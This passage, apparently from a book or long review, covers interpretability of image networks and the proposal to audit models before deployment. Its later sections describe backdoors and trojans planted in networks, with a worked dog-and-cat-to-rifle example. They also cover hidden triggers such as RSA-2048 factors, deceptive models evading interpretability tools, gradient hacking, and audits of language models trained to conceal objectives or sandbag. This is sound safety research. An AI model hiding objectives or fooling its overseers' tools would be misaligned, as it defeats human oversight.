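Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

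Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which detects one dog feature with an activation of 1. A car activates all 100 of them at 0.1. A later neuron can still detect cars by computing

$$\max(0,\; 0.1a_1 + 0.1a_2 + \dots + 0.1a_{100} - 0.5)$$

For a car, the weighted sum is 1, so the output is 0.5. A single dog feature gives a sum of 0.1, so the output is zero. The network has stored 101 features in 100 neurons. The method fails when too many dog features appear at once. Seven of them give a sum of 0.7, and the later neuron responds as if there were a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs.

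An inspector who examines these neurons individually finds dog detectors that also respond to cars for no obvious reason. They are polysemantic, like the neuron in the previous section that responded to both cats and cars. Visualizations of that neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, with no sign of a subtle shared property.

Polysemantic neurons make weights seriously harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Some of these may be important to the network and others may be side effects of the sharing, but the weight is the same for all of them. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network into one with a separate neuron for each feature or train networks that don't have the problem. Olah also asked whether some features had gone unnoticed because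 they were always a small part of many neurons. An inspector who checked only the main meaning of each neuron would miss such features.

### Whether other networks learn the same features

The evidence for universality is best in the first layer. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that this layer, in every vision model the team had examined, consists mostly of color contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. In later layers, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail. Both kinds appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different designs, and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes.

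The team described this evidence as "anecdotal". Earlier researchers had shown that separately trained networks contain neurons with highly correlated activations, but correlated neurons can detect different features. A neuron for fur and a neuron for a dog's body, for example, would be correlated because most photographs of dogs contain both. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to identify matching features in several layers and then find the same pattern of weights between them.

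Cammarata and colleagues planned to publish a comparison of curve detectors across models as the third part of their work on the family, but Distill's list of articles in the circuits series doesn't include one. Some networks also seemed harder to read. Olah noted that certain networks trained to play Atari games seemed to have few meaningful features, and he left open why. This is especially concerning for safety work because those networks, unlike InceptionV1, choose actions.

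### Turning a network into readable code

In Evan Hubinger's account, Olah had a much larger ambition, a kind of reverse compilation. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions. Olah hoped to turn a trained network into code that people could understand. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network, and people could read any part of it.

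In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai, a regular participant in debates about AI alignment, asked whether "faithful" meant that the code had to give exactly the same output for every input or only capture the important elements. He doubted that an exact match was possible, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code with discrete ones. He also didn't see how capturing only the important elements would work, and asked whether anyone had tried it on a toy network of 100 neurons.

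Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, replied that faithfulness was a matter of degree, since rounding in computers made identical outputs nearly impossible. He proposed calling an interpretable network faithful if it could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. People could round its weights or remove those that didn't affect accuracy, but Goh ruled out networks that only approximated the original. He also said people understand many numerical algorithms, such as SIFT, an older method for finding matching points in images. As for a toy network, the team was already working on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

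Goh's definition is testable, but it may be too weak for safety purposes. The two kettle classifiers with equal scores could replace each other with no loss of accuracy, though one relied on stoves and the other on shapes. A readable replacement could match the original's accuracy but lack the unusual behavior that an inspector needs to find. To rule this out, researchers would also have to compare the two networks' hidden layers and their answers on individual images, including unusual ones.

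By 2020 the team was still far from meeting even Goh's definition for InceptionV1. That June, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Coverage was around 80% in the early layers. He added that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully explain just one. The hand-built curve circuit is the closest thing to a translated section of code, but its published test only compares responses to drawn curves and doesn't measure whether InceptionV1 keeps its accuracy with the artificial neurons in place.

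### Doubts about meaningful neurons

Many researchers doubted that meaningful neurons were the right place to look. One reason was an experiment in which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They gave each neuron a score for class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

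Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron with an average of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores $4/8 = 0.5$, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. The researchers then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Researchers also found no evidence that selective neurons mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

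These results don't directly contradict the work on curves. Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity for classes and said they hadn't examined selectivity for features. Clocks, wheels and bowls all contain curves, so a perfect curve detector could have a low class-selectivity score. Removing one neuron may also do little damage because others carry the same information. But the experiment shows that a network doesn't necessarily depend on a neuron just because its meaning is obvious. An inspector who spends most of their time on the clearest neurons could learn little about how the network reaches its decisions.

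Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a more troubling reason for doubt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), where they argued that networks may rely on patterns people can't see. They altered each training photograph almost imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

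The network classified CIFAR-10 images with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, even though the new labels had nothing to do with what people could see in the training pictures. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%, against 96.6% after normal training. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because an attacker can reverse them with small changes to the image.

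Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks use such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also thought that the restrictions researchers place on feature visualization were hiding these features. If they are right, the network was using some of the fine patterns that researchers suppressed to get readable pictures.

Later papers have questioned how much the theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the non-robust patterns are genuinely useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial images that don't use them and seem to exploit weaknesses specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for images of this second kind. Neither objection removes the difficulty for the first claim in *Zoom In*, because the curve detectors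 react sharply to changes people can barely see. "Detects curves" therefore describes their main function but not all of their behavior.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that striking pictures made interpretability researchers feel they understood a network, whether or not the pictures were accurate. They listed Olah and colleagues' 2020 work among studies that supported their claims only with visualization or other qualitative evidence. They considered the existence of a curve neuron a weak result because it doesn't show that the network needs the neuron.

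They used curves to illustrate what a strong hypothesis would look like. If single curve neurons matter, removing them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the neurons most selective for curves should lower it most. If the network relies more on curve directions spread over many neurons, removing one such direction should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron. Either result would count against one of the two views.

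The criticism is partly unfair to the work on curves, which included counts, drawn stimuli and a working reconstruction. Olah and colleagues had also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Removing the right-facing dog-head detector was such a test. But Leavitt and Morcos asked for measured effects on accuracy, compared with a competing explanation, and the evidence for high-level circuits in particular did not meet that standard.

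### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

Progress on polysemantic neurons came from a tool that researchers first used widely on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant list, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the current image. There can be many more features than neurons. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. In the example with 100 dog neurons, it should rewrite the hundred activations of 0.1 as one "car" feature with a strength of 1.

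In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers, training on 5 billion lists of activations. In the layer mixed3b, Gorton studied the part that contains most of the curve detectors and allowed eight times as many features as neurons.

None of the ten curve neurons responded strongly to curves at certain orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton used an autoencoder and found features that matched the known curve neurons, and new ones that filled several of the gaps. The autoencoder also split one of the double curve neurons into a feature for each of its two curves, plus a leftover double curve. So even the family the team had studied for months was incomplete, because some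 of its members existed only as directions spread over several neurons. This supports the first claim in *Zoom In*, which was about directions, but counts against the team's usual practice of studying single neurons.

The autoencoder also helped with neurons that had already seemed fairly clear. It separated one neuron in mixed3b, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a detector for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Gorton described the work as a very early report and gave examples, but did not systematically count how many features were interpretable. Gorton still relied largely on photographs and feature visualization to interpret the features.

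Gorton suspected that the leftover double curve was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double curve became weaker and the two single curves became stronger, which fits that suspicion. This change also means that the features an inspector sees depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of instability as an obstacle to using interpretability to find and fix faults. The paper says work on mechanisms makes more testable claims than the studies Leavitt and Morcos criticized. But it argues that a claim about a fault is properly testable only if researchers have a stable unit to intervene on, can predict the intervention's effect, and have decided beforehand what would count as failure.

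## The proposal to audit a network before deployment

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups argued that people should inspect a trained network before relying on it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is mostly about interfaces, but it ends with the hope that interpretability will give people meaningful oversight of AI systems and help make those systems safe and fair. Olah and his coauthors, who had discussed the connection to safety with Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, warned that such uses would require trustworthy tools because the stakes could be high.

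In September 2018, the safety team at the AI company DeepMind divided technical safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system should do, robustness means keeping it working as intended when conditions change, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. The team put inspection under assurance, as a safeguard against faults that designers had failed to prevent.

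In March 2019, OpenAI presented activation atlases as a way to make auditing a network more like reviewing code. People could use them to find problems they hadn't anticipated, such as a classifier's reliance on a proxy.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the fullest version of the argument. By Hubinger's account, Olah saw four ways interpretability could make AI safer, and he ranked auditing first. Auditing would give developers a mulligan, or second try, because they could throw out a network that had learned a dangerous proxy.

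*An analytic perspective on AI alignment* also calls for judging a system before deployment, because a deployed system might do harm before anyone could detect the problem and stop it. *Transparency and AGI safety* illustrates the idea with an AI meant to run a paperclip factory. Its overseers look inside, find that it has been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to put it in charge. The post concedes that nobody was close to reading off everything a network knows.

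### What the argument assumes

None of these texts breaks the argument into steps, but it depends on four premises:

1. Networks learn things that their makers didn't intend, and ordinary testing misses some of them.
2. These things leave traces inside the network that people can read.
3. Overseers can find the traces reliably, without luck.
4. Overseers can discard a faulty network and train a better one.

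Networks almost certainly learn unintended things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives two reasons why people who judge a model only by its outputs may not notice. A bias may be so subtle and widespread that no single output looks wrong. Or the model's way of making decisions may have bad consequences only on problems that were not in its training.

Even under favorable conditions, a long record of good behavior proves less than one might expect. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from 2019, Hubinger considered a model that has some fixed chance of behaving unacceptably each time it runs. (An honest mistake counts as acceptable.) If every value of that chance seems equally likely beforehand, and the model then behaves acceptably $n$ times in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in the next $m$ uses is

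$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

After a million good runs, the risk of a failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses, but 50% over the next million. The calculation also assumes that the model will behave the same way in use as in training. The kettle classifier doesn't meet this condition, because it behaves differently when a customer puts a teapot on a stove.

It is less certain that people can read the traces. Ideally, one neuron would respond only to stoves and have a large positive weight to the "kettle" logit. But the network might spread its response to stoves over many polysemantic neurons, or rely on patterns that people can't see. Approving a network also takes more knowledge than rejecting one. A single stove neuron may be enough to reject the classifier, but to approve it, an overseer has to know that no part of it does anything dangerous, including the parts that nobody has explained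 yet.

Olah's team wanted a way to find problems without having to "get lucky". The tools of 2018 were far from this. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours just to understand the many channels that each slightly affect an output. A network can also have several faults. If it has ten separate ones and an inspection has a 90% chance of finding each, the inspection will find all ten only 35% of the time.

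Retraining helps only if it produces a different network, and if the kettle team reuses the same photographs, the new network will probably also use stoves as a proxy for kettles. An inspection that identifies the stove is therefore much more useful than one that only reports a problem, because the team then knows to collect photographs of teapots on stoves.

A team that doesn't know the cause could keep training networks until one passes, but this works badly when faults are common. Suppose an inspection catches 80% of faulty networks and never rejects a good one. If half of all trained networks are faulty, about 17% of those that pass will be faulty. If 95% are faulty, about 79% of those that pass will be. The same inspection gives a worse result in the second case because so few of the networks are good.

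### Inspecting a model as it develops

Olah hoped developers would keep auditing as they built more and more capable systems, and find problems early instead of waiting until just before deployment to look for them.

One advantage is that overseers can find out when a fault began. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a search through successive versions of a model, starting with the one from halfway through training. If that version has the fault, the overseers search the first half of training, and if not, the second. They keep halving the range in this way, so 1,024 saved versions take ten inspections. They then retrain from just before the fault appeared, in a way that avoids it. The search relies on a fault staying in the network once it has appeared.

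*Transparency and AGI safety* argues that early inspection could also let overseers shut down a model while it is still acquiring a dangerous skill, because models learn gradually.

Hubinger's further reason was deception. In his 2020 overview of safety proposals, he considered a scheme in which a person inspects a model repeatedly during training, with help from an earlier version of that model. He thought the inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it started to appear. After that, the model might begin to hide what it was doing, which would make the overseer's job much harder.

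### The auditing game

The auditing game, as Hubinger's 2019 post calls it, was the OpenAI Clarity team's way to measure its progress toward reliable audits. One researcher changes a trained network. Another gets only the changed network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at images that the network gets wrong. In Hubinger's example, the changed network labels any image that contains both a dog and a cat as a rifle. If few test images show both animals, the network's accuracy will barely change.

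Hubinger doesn't describe how any round of the game went, so the following round is invented. It uses simplified numbers and the tools that researchers had by 2020.

The attacker picks a little-used neuron near the end of the network and rewrites its weights. An earlier neuron responds to dogs with activation $d$, and another responds to cats with activation $c$. Neither usually goes above 10. The rewritten neuron computes

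$$r = \max(0,\; d + c - 12)$$

and the attacker gives it a weight of 5 to the "rifle" logit.

| Photograph | $d$ | $c$ | $r$ | Added to the "rifle" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and cat | 9 | 8 | 5 | 25 |

The extra 25 is enough for "rifle" to beat every other label. The auditor, who doesn't know which labels the change affects, might proceed like this:

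1. For each of the 1,000 labels, the auditor lists the ten neurons in the last hidden layer with the largest weights to its logit, and looks at their feature visualizations. At ten seconds each, 10,000 pictures take about 28 hours.
2. Under "rifle", most of the pictures show barrels and wooden stocks, but one shows fur, a muzzle and pointed ears.
3. The neuron might simply be polysemantic and respond to either animal. The auditor generates several varied pictures for it, and all of them contain parts of both animals. This suggests that the neuron needs the two together.
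4. The auditor checks this against the weights. The neuron has positive weights from two earlier neurons and a constant of −12, so neither input can activate it alone.
5. Photographs and visualizations confirm that the two earlier neurons respond to dogs and cats. The auditor announces that images with both animals become rifles.

Other tools would have been less useful. The rewritten neuron is inactive for a photograph of a dog alone, so its attribution is zero and it appears at the bottom of the semantic dictionary. An activation atlas might include a few photographs of a dog and a cat together, but it would probably average them with many ordinary photographs of dogs and cats.

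The attacker could also make the change harder to find by retraining the network on relabeled photographs instead of editing it by hand. Retraining might spread the new rule over hundreds of neurons, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

The ban on looking at errors is difficult to apply strictly, because feature visualization runs the network on artificial images, and the network may label the picture of a dog mixed with a cat "rifle". The rule still has a clear purpose, since an auditor who could test photographs until the network mislabeled one might win without learning anything about how the network works.

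Olah hoped that researchers who could reliably win against an opponent would also be more reliable at catching alignment problems. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody hides an ordinary proxy on purpose. But the auditor in the game knows there is something to find and can keep searching until they find it. In a real audit, the network may have no serious fault, and the overseer has to decide when to stop looking, with nobody to confirm the answer afterwards.

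Planted changes may also be easier to describe than natural ones. This rule can be stated in a sentence about dogs, cats and rifles because a person thought of it, but a fault that arises in training might depend on a texture that has no name. Anthropic later reduced this difference by training a language model to have a hidden objective. Three of four teams uncovered it, according to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

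An auditor's reliability is also hard to establish from a small number of rounds. An auditor who misses a quarter of all planted changes still has about a 6% chance of winning ten rounds in a row.

### Training on what the tools show

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed a more ambitious use of inspection. Researchers were already training models on human feedback about their outputs. Olah and his coauthors suggested that people could also give feedback on how a model reached its decisions. Training might then produce models that "make the right decisions" and do so "for the right reasons". Olah later compared this to asking students to show their work.

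This is technically possible because a computer can calculate gradients through nearly all of these tools, just as it does through the network. The kettle team could add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, |A_{\text{stove}}|$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ measures the errors in the labels, $A_{\text{stove}}$ is the attribution of the stove neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the stove neuron had an attribution of 3.6. The learning algorithm would now adjust the weights to reduce it.

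At best, the network starts to rely on spouts and handles. But it could also spread its response to stoves over 36 other neurons, each with an attribution of 0.1. The penalty would fall to zero and an inspector would see no important stove neuron, but the network would still classify a teapot on a stove as a kettle. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the stove still helps predict the training labels and the penalty applies to only one of the ways to use it.

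The 2018 article itself warned that such training optimizes a model to look right in the interface and "may lead to the model fooling us". It added that this feedback puts interpretability tools in an adversarial setting, where they have to be more trustworthy than in ordinary research. Even if the training seems to work, a good score from the tool is no longer independent evidence that the network is safe, because developers trained the network to get that score. Olah tended to prefer using the tools as an independent check.

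#### Comparing versions of a model

Re-inspecting a whole network after every stage of training would be slow. The Clarity team was working on an alternative called model diffing, a systematic way to compare models and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts. An overseer who had already examined one version of the kettle classifier could then focus on what had changed in the next, such as a stronger connection from stoves to "kettle".

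A list of changed weights wouldn't be enough for this, because nearly every weight changes a little during training and most of the changes mean nothing to a reader. Comparing two separately trained networks is harder still, because neuron 12 in one might serve the same function as neuron 340 in the other, or have no counterpart. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised this problem in 2018 and asked whether researchers could find the most similar neurons in completely different models.

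Hubinger hoped diffing would let overseers follow a model through training. He thought it might even help with gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. However, a comparison reveals only differences, so it would not reveal a fault that the inspection of the first version had missed.

#### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger built on an idea of Christiano's to propose relaxed adversarial training, which combines inspection with training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the training algorithm penalizes the model for that behavior. This fails if the adversary can't produce an input that triggers the bad behavior.

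Christiano's example was a model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the adversary would have to find them to trigger the bad behavior. If somebody published them after the model was in use, the bad behavior would begin. A much simpler trigger, such as a date after the end of training, could have a similar effect.

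In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe a situation, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, which could be a person with help from a version of the model, then estimates how likely the situation is in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. The penalty is based on the worst description, $\alpha$, that the adversary can find:

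$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

If the factors have a 2% chance of appearing and the model then has a 90% chance of misbehaving, the probability of both is 1.8%. If another description applies to 10% of inputs but the model has only a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on them, the probability of both is 0.01%, so the adversary would choose the factors.

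The overseer can't get the 90% from a test, because nobody can supply the factors, so it has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger proposed that the overseer should remain uncertain by default about models that nobody understands. A model could then avoid the penalty only if it was transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it was acceptable.

Hubinger thought the hardest condition to meet was that a model like this had to exist, perform competitively and be reasonably easy to find through training. Researchers might meet it by inspecting trained models, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing network structures that are easier to understand, and he expected them to need some combination of the three. If no method could make models transparent enough, he thought the approach was unlikely to work. Relaxed adversarial training therefore needs much better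 interpretability tools than a one-time audit for proxies does.

### Designing networks deliberately

Olah also hoped that interpretability would change how people build networks. Researchers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever did best on the benchmarks. If they understood why a model worked, they could design the next one deliberately and might have a better idea of how it could fail. He expected attitudes to change as well, and used bridges as an analogy. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realize why a bigger one would be dangerous, but once they have seen an engineer analyze a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done that analysis.

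The same understanding could help developers build more powerful AI sooner. Olah agreed that this was a real drawback, but thought the benefits would probably be greater. He thought much depended on whether deliberate design could outperform automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network structures. If it could, capabilities would advance faster, but researchers would also move toward models they understood. If it couldn't, interpretability wouldn't speed up capabilities and would still be useful for auditing.

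Interpretability could speed up capabilities without improving understanding, because researchers who work by trial and error could use the new explanations to narrow their search and end up with stronger models that they understand no better than the old ones. Olah, however, thought that deliberate design was far from competing with existing methods, and he expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up capabilities.

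### Models that try to deceive the tools

The original case for auditing was about problems such as the stove proxy and didn't claim to cover deceptive alignment. In Hubinger's account, an audit gives developers a useful second chance as long as the AI "isn't actively trying to deceive your interpretability tools".

Hubinger's 2020 overview made the same distinction. One proposal he assessed was to train an agent in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, and then inspect it before deployment. He found it "quite plausible" that this would catch proxies, but unlikely that it would catch a deceptive model, because it could be very hard to build tools that work on a model that is trying to trick them. He thought developers would probably have to make the checks part of training, so that deception never arose.

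An overseer who steps in early enough during training has to recognize only the beginnings of deception, in a model that isn't yet hiding anything. The task is easier in that respect, but training could still teach the model to look good to the tools. The auditing game tests neither situation, because a person hides the change before the inspection starts and the network itself does nothing to mislead the auditor.

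Since the beginnings of deception might be hard to see, Hubinger suggested looking for a property that would rule it out. His main candidate was myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, regardless of its consequences. It therefore has no reason to behave well before deployment in order to pursue other goals afterward. Overseers might find it easier to confirm that a model is myopic than to search it for deception.

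Hubinger was not confident that overseers would be able to detect a deceptive model. Even an overseer more capable than the model could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find, and he thought which was easier would depend on the quality of the tools. In 2019 he had also described a model that isn't deceptive when overseers inspect it but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. To approve such a model safely, overseers would have to work out how its behavior could change after deployment, as well as what it was doing during the inspection.

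## What inspections of networks have caught

If auditing works, people who look inside networks should sometimes find faults that testing has missed. By the end of 2020, researchers had published a few examples. An example is good evidence for auditing if nobody suspected the fault before the inspection and somebody then confirmed it by changing the input or the network. It is stronger evidence if ordinary behavioral tests would probably have missed the fault.

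### Dumbbells, horses and a video game

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues checked what a network had learned about particular labels by generating images for each one, an early form of feature visualization. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

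The inspection found this problem before anyone had looked for it. But the researchers didn't report how the network classified a photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor. The procedure draws whatever raises the score for "dumbbell", and an arm could raise that score even in a network that reliably recognizes dumbbells on their own. Testing the network on a few dozen photographs of dumbbells on a rack would have shown whether it could recognize them without an arm, with no need to look inside it.

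Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described a better-confirmed case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors*. They used heatmaps, a form of attribution to pixels, to examine an older type of image classifier that wasn't a neural network. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source, and the heatmaps showed that the classifier was relying on it. The classifier stopped recognizing the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labeled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. The test photographs had the same tags, so good test scores didn't reveal the problem, as with the stove in the kettle example.

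*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, November 2020) examined an agent instead of a classifier. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used attribution to work out why the agent had lost certain levels, so the inspection explained failures that ordinary play had already exposed. To check their understanding, they edited the weights so that the agent no longer responded to one type of obstacle, and it then failed more often at that obstacle specifically.

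### What the activation atlases revealed

The strongest early cases come from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Besides the general map of a layer, Carter and colleagues made atlases that compare two labels. These keep only the activations that contribute to at least one of the two, and they place each picture further left or right depending on which label it supports more. The researchers described three comparisons in InceptionV1:

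- **Snorkel and scuba diver.** On the scuba side was something round, shiny and metallic. Those activations most strongly supported a third label, "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks.
- **Grey whale and great white shark.** One picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to the stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.
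- **Frying pan and wok.** Noodles appeared on the wok side. The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

Each comparison led to a prediction that the researchers could test by pasting something into a photograph. They added a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top label changed to "baseball".

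They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted the network to get wrong. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 out of 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. Because a patch could change the label just by hiding the whale, they also tested patches of random noise for comparison.

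OpenAI reported that noodles in the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time, while some of the other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. The noodles are still the more important finding for auditing. The baseball works because one detector responds to two different things, and baseballs and whales rarely appear in the same photograph. Noodles in a frying pan are common, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of a wok. OpenAI compared reliance on this kind of proxy to problems of fairness and bias.

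Carter and colleagues said the atlas had revealed these patches before they knew to look for them. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the baseball problem, because the test set would need to include photographs of whales with baseballs. Someone might have found the noodle problem without the atlas by looking through the frying pans that the network had labeled as woks and noticing the noodles in them.

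The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one model and that not every comparison produced a usable patch. Pictures from an atlas also varied in how well they worked as patches, and some did not work at all. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool the network, worked much more reliably. The researchers also thought a different approach would probably be better for finding such weaknesses systematically. A network with 1,000 labels has 499,500 pairs to compare, so an auditor who spent one minute on each would need about four years of full-time work.

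### Planted faults in image classifiers

A method is hard to judge from its successes alone, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. The auditing game avoids this problem by having one party plant the fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to compare interpretability tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a 50-layer network. Each trojan caused the network to mislabel images that contained a trigger.

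The researchers planted the trojans by retraining the network on data that included a few altered or relabeled photographs, one in every 3,000 for most triggers. Four triggers were small patches, four were changes to the style of the whole picture, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs. Three examples show how different they were:

| Trigger | Photographs affected | False label | How often it worked |
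|---|---|---|---|
| A smiley-face patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| A wood-grain style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| A fork in the picture | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |

Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger patch, measuring how well each method highlighted the patch. Most did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. The test was easier than a real audit, where finding an image of the trigger is most of the work.

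The second test covered nine methods that create images from scratch, so the auditor doesn't need a photograph of the trigger. They included several forms of feature visualization and two new methods of the researchers' own. Each method made 100 images for every trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

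No single method helped people succeed more than half the time. The 2017 version of feature visualization, which builds images from waves, was among the worst. People did better with a version that used a small network to draw the images, and with methods designed to produce adversarial patches. They did best when they saw images from all nine methods together, though the advantage over the best single methods wasn't statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

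For each false label, Casper and colleagues found the ten neurons in the last hidden layer that did most to raise its logit, and made pictures of them. The auditor in the previous section's invented game won this way, but in the real experiment these pictures were less helpful than pictures made for the label itself. The researchers thought this was because a trigger usually activates a pattern of several neurons, and many of the ten had little to do with it.

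The task was easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers already knew which label was affected and applied the tools to it, participants only had to pick the trigger from a short list, and trojans tend to create unusually strong associations. It was harder in another way, because participants saw only the images and couldn't follow up a suspicion by checking weights or trying photographs, as an auditor could. Behavioral testing might have been enough to find some of the natural triggers. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, so someone who looked through the pictures wrongly labeled "cicada" could have found the pattern without these tools.

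### A language model with a hidden objective

By 2025, researchers were playing the auditing game with language models. In the best-known round, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated grader used in training, including by exploiting the grader's flaws, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders and having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal information that it wouldn't give as the assistant.

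Teams of people can play a given round only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For this reason, researchers in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents investigate the same model many times. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

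A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They concluded that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model helps. But the researchers had also used this model while developing the agents, so success rates may be lower on other models. Searching the training data also requires a different kind of access from reading activations, and outside auditors may have neither.

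Auditors did worse in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The team had to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities, and it classified only one correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

### When inside access helps, and when it doesn't

Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One was to give only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

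The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using many different openings written by a second AI. The next two best tools, which also worked only with text, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The researchers also tried five tools that read or changed activations. How much these helped depended on how the target models had learned their behavior and how the researchers had trained them not to confess it:

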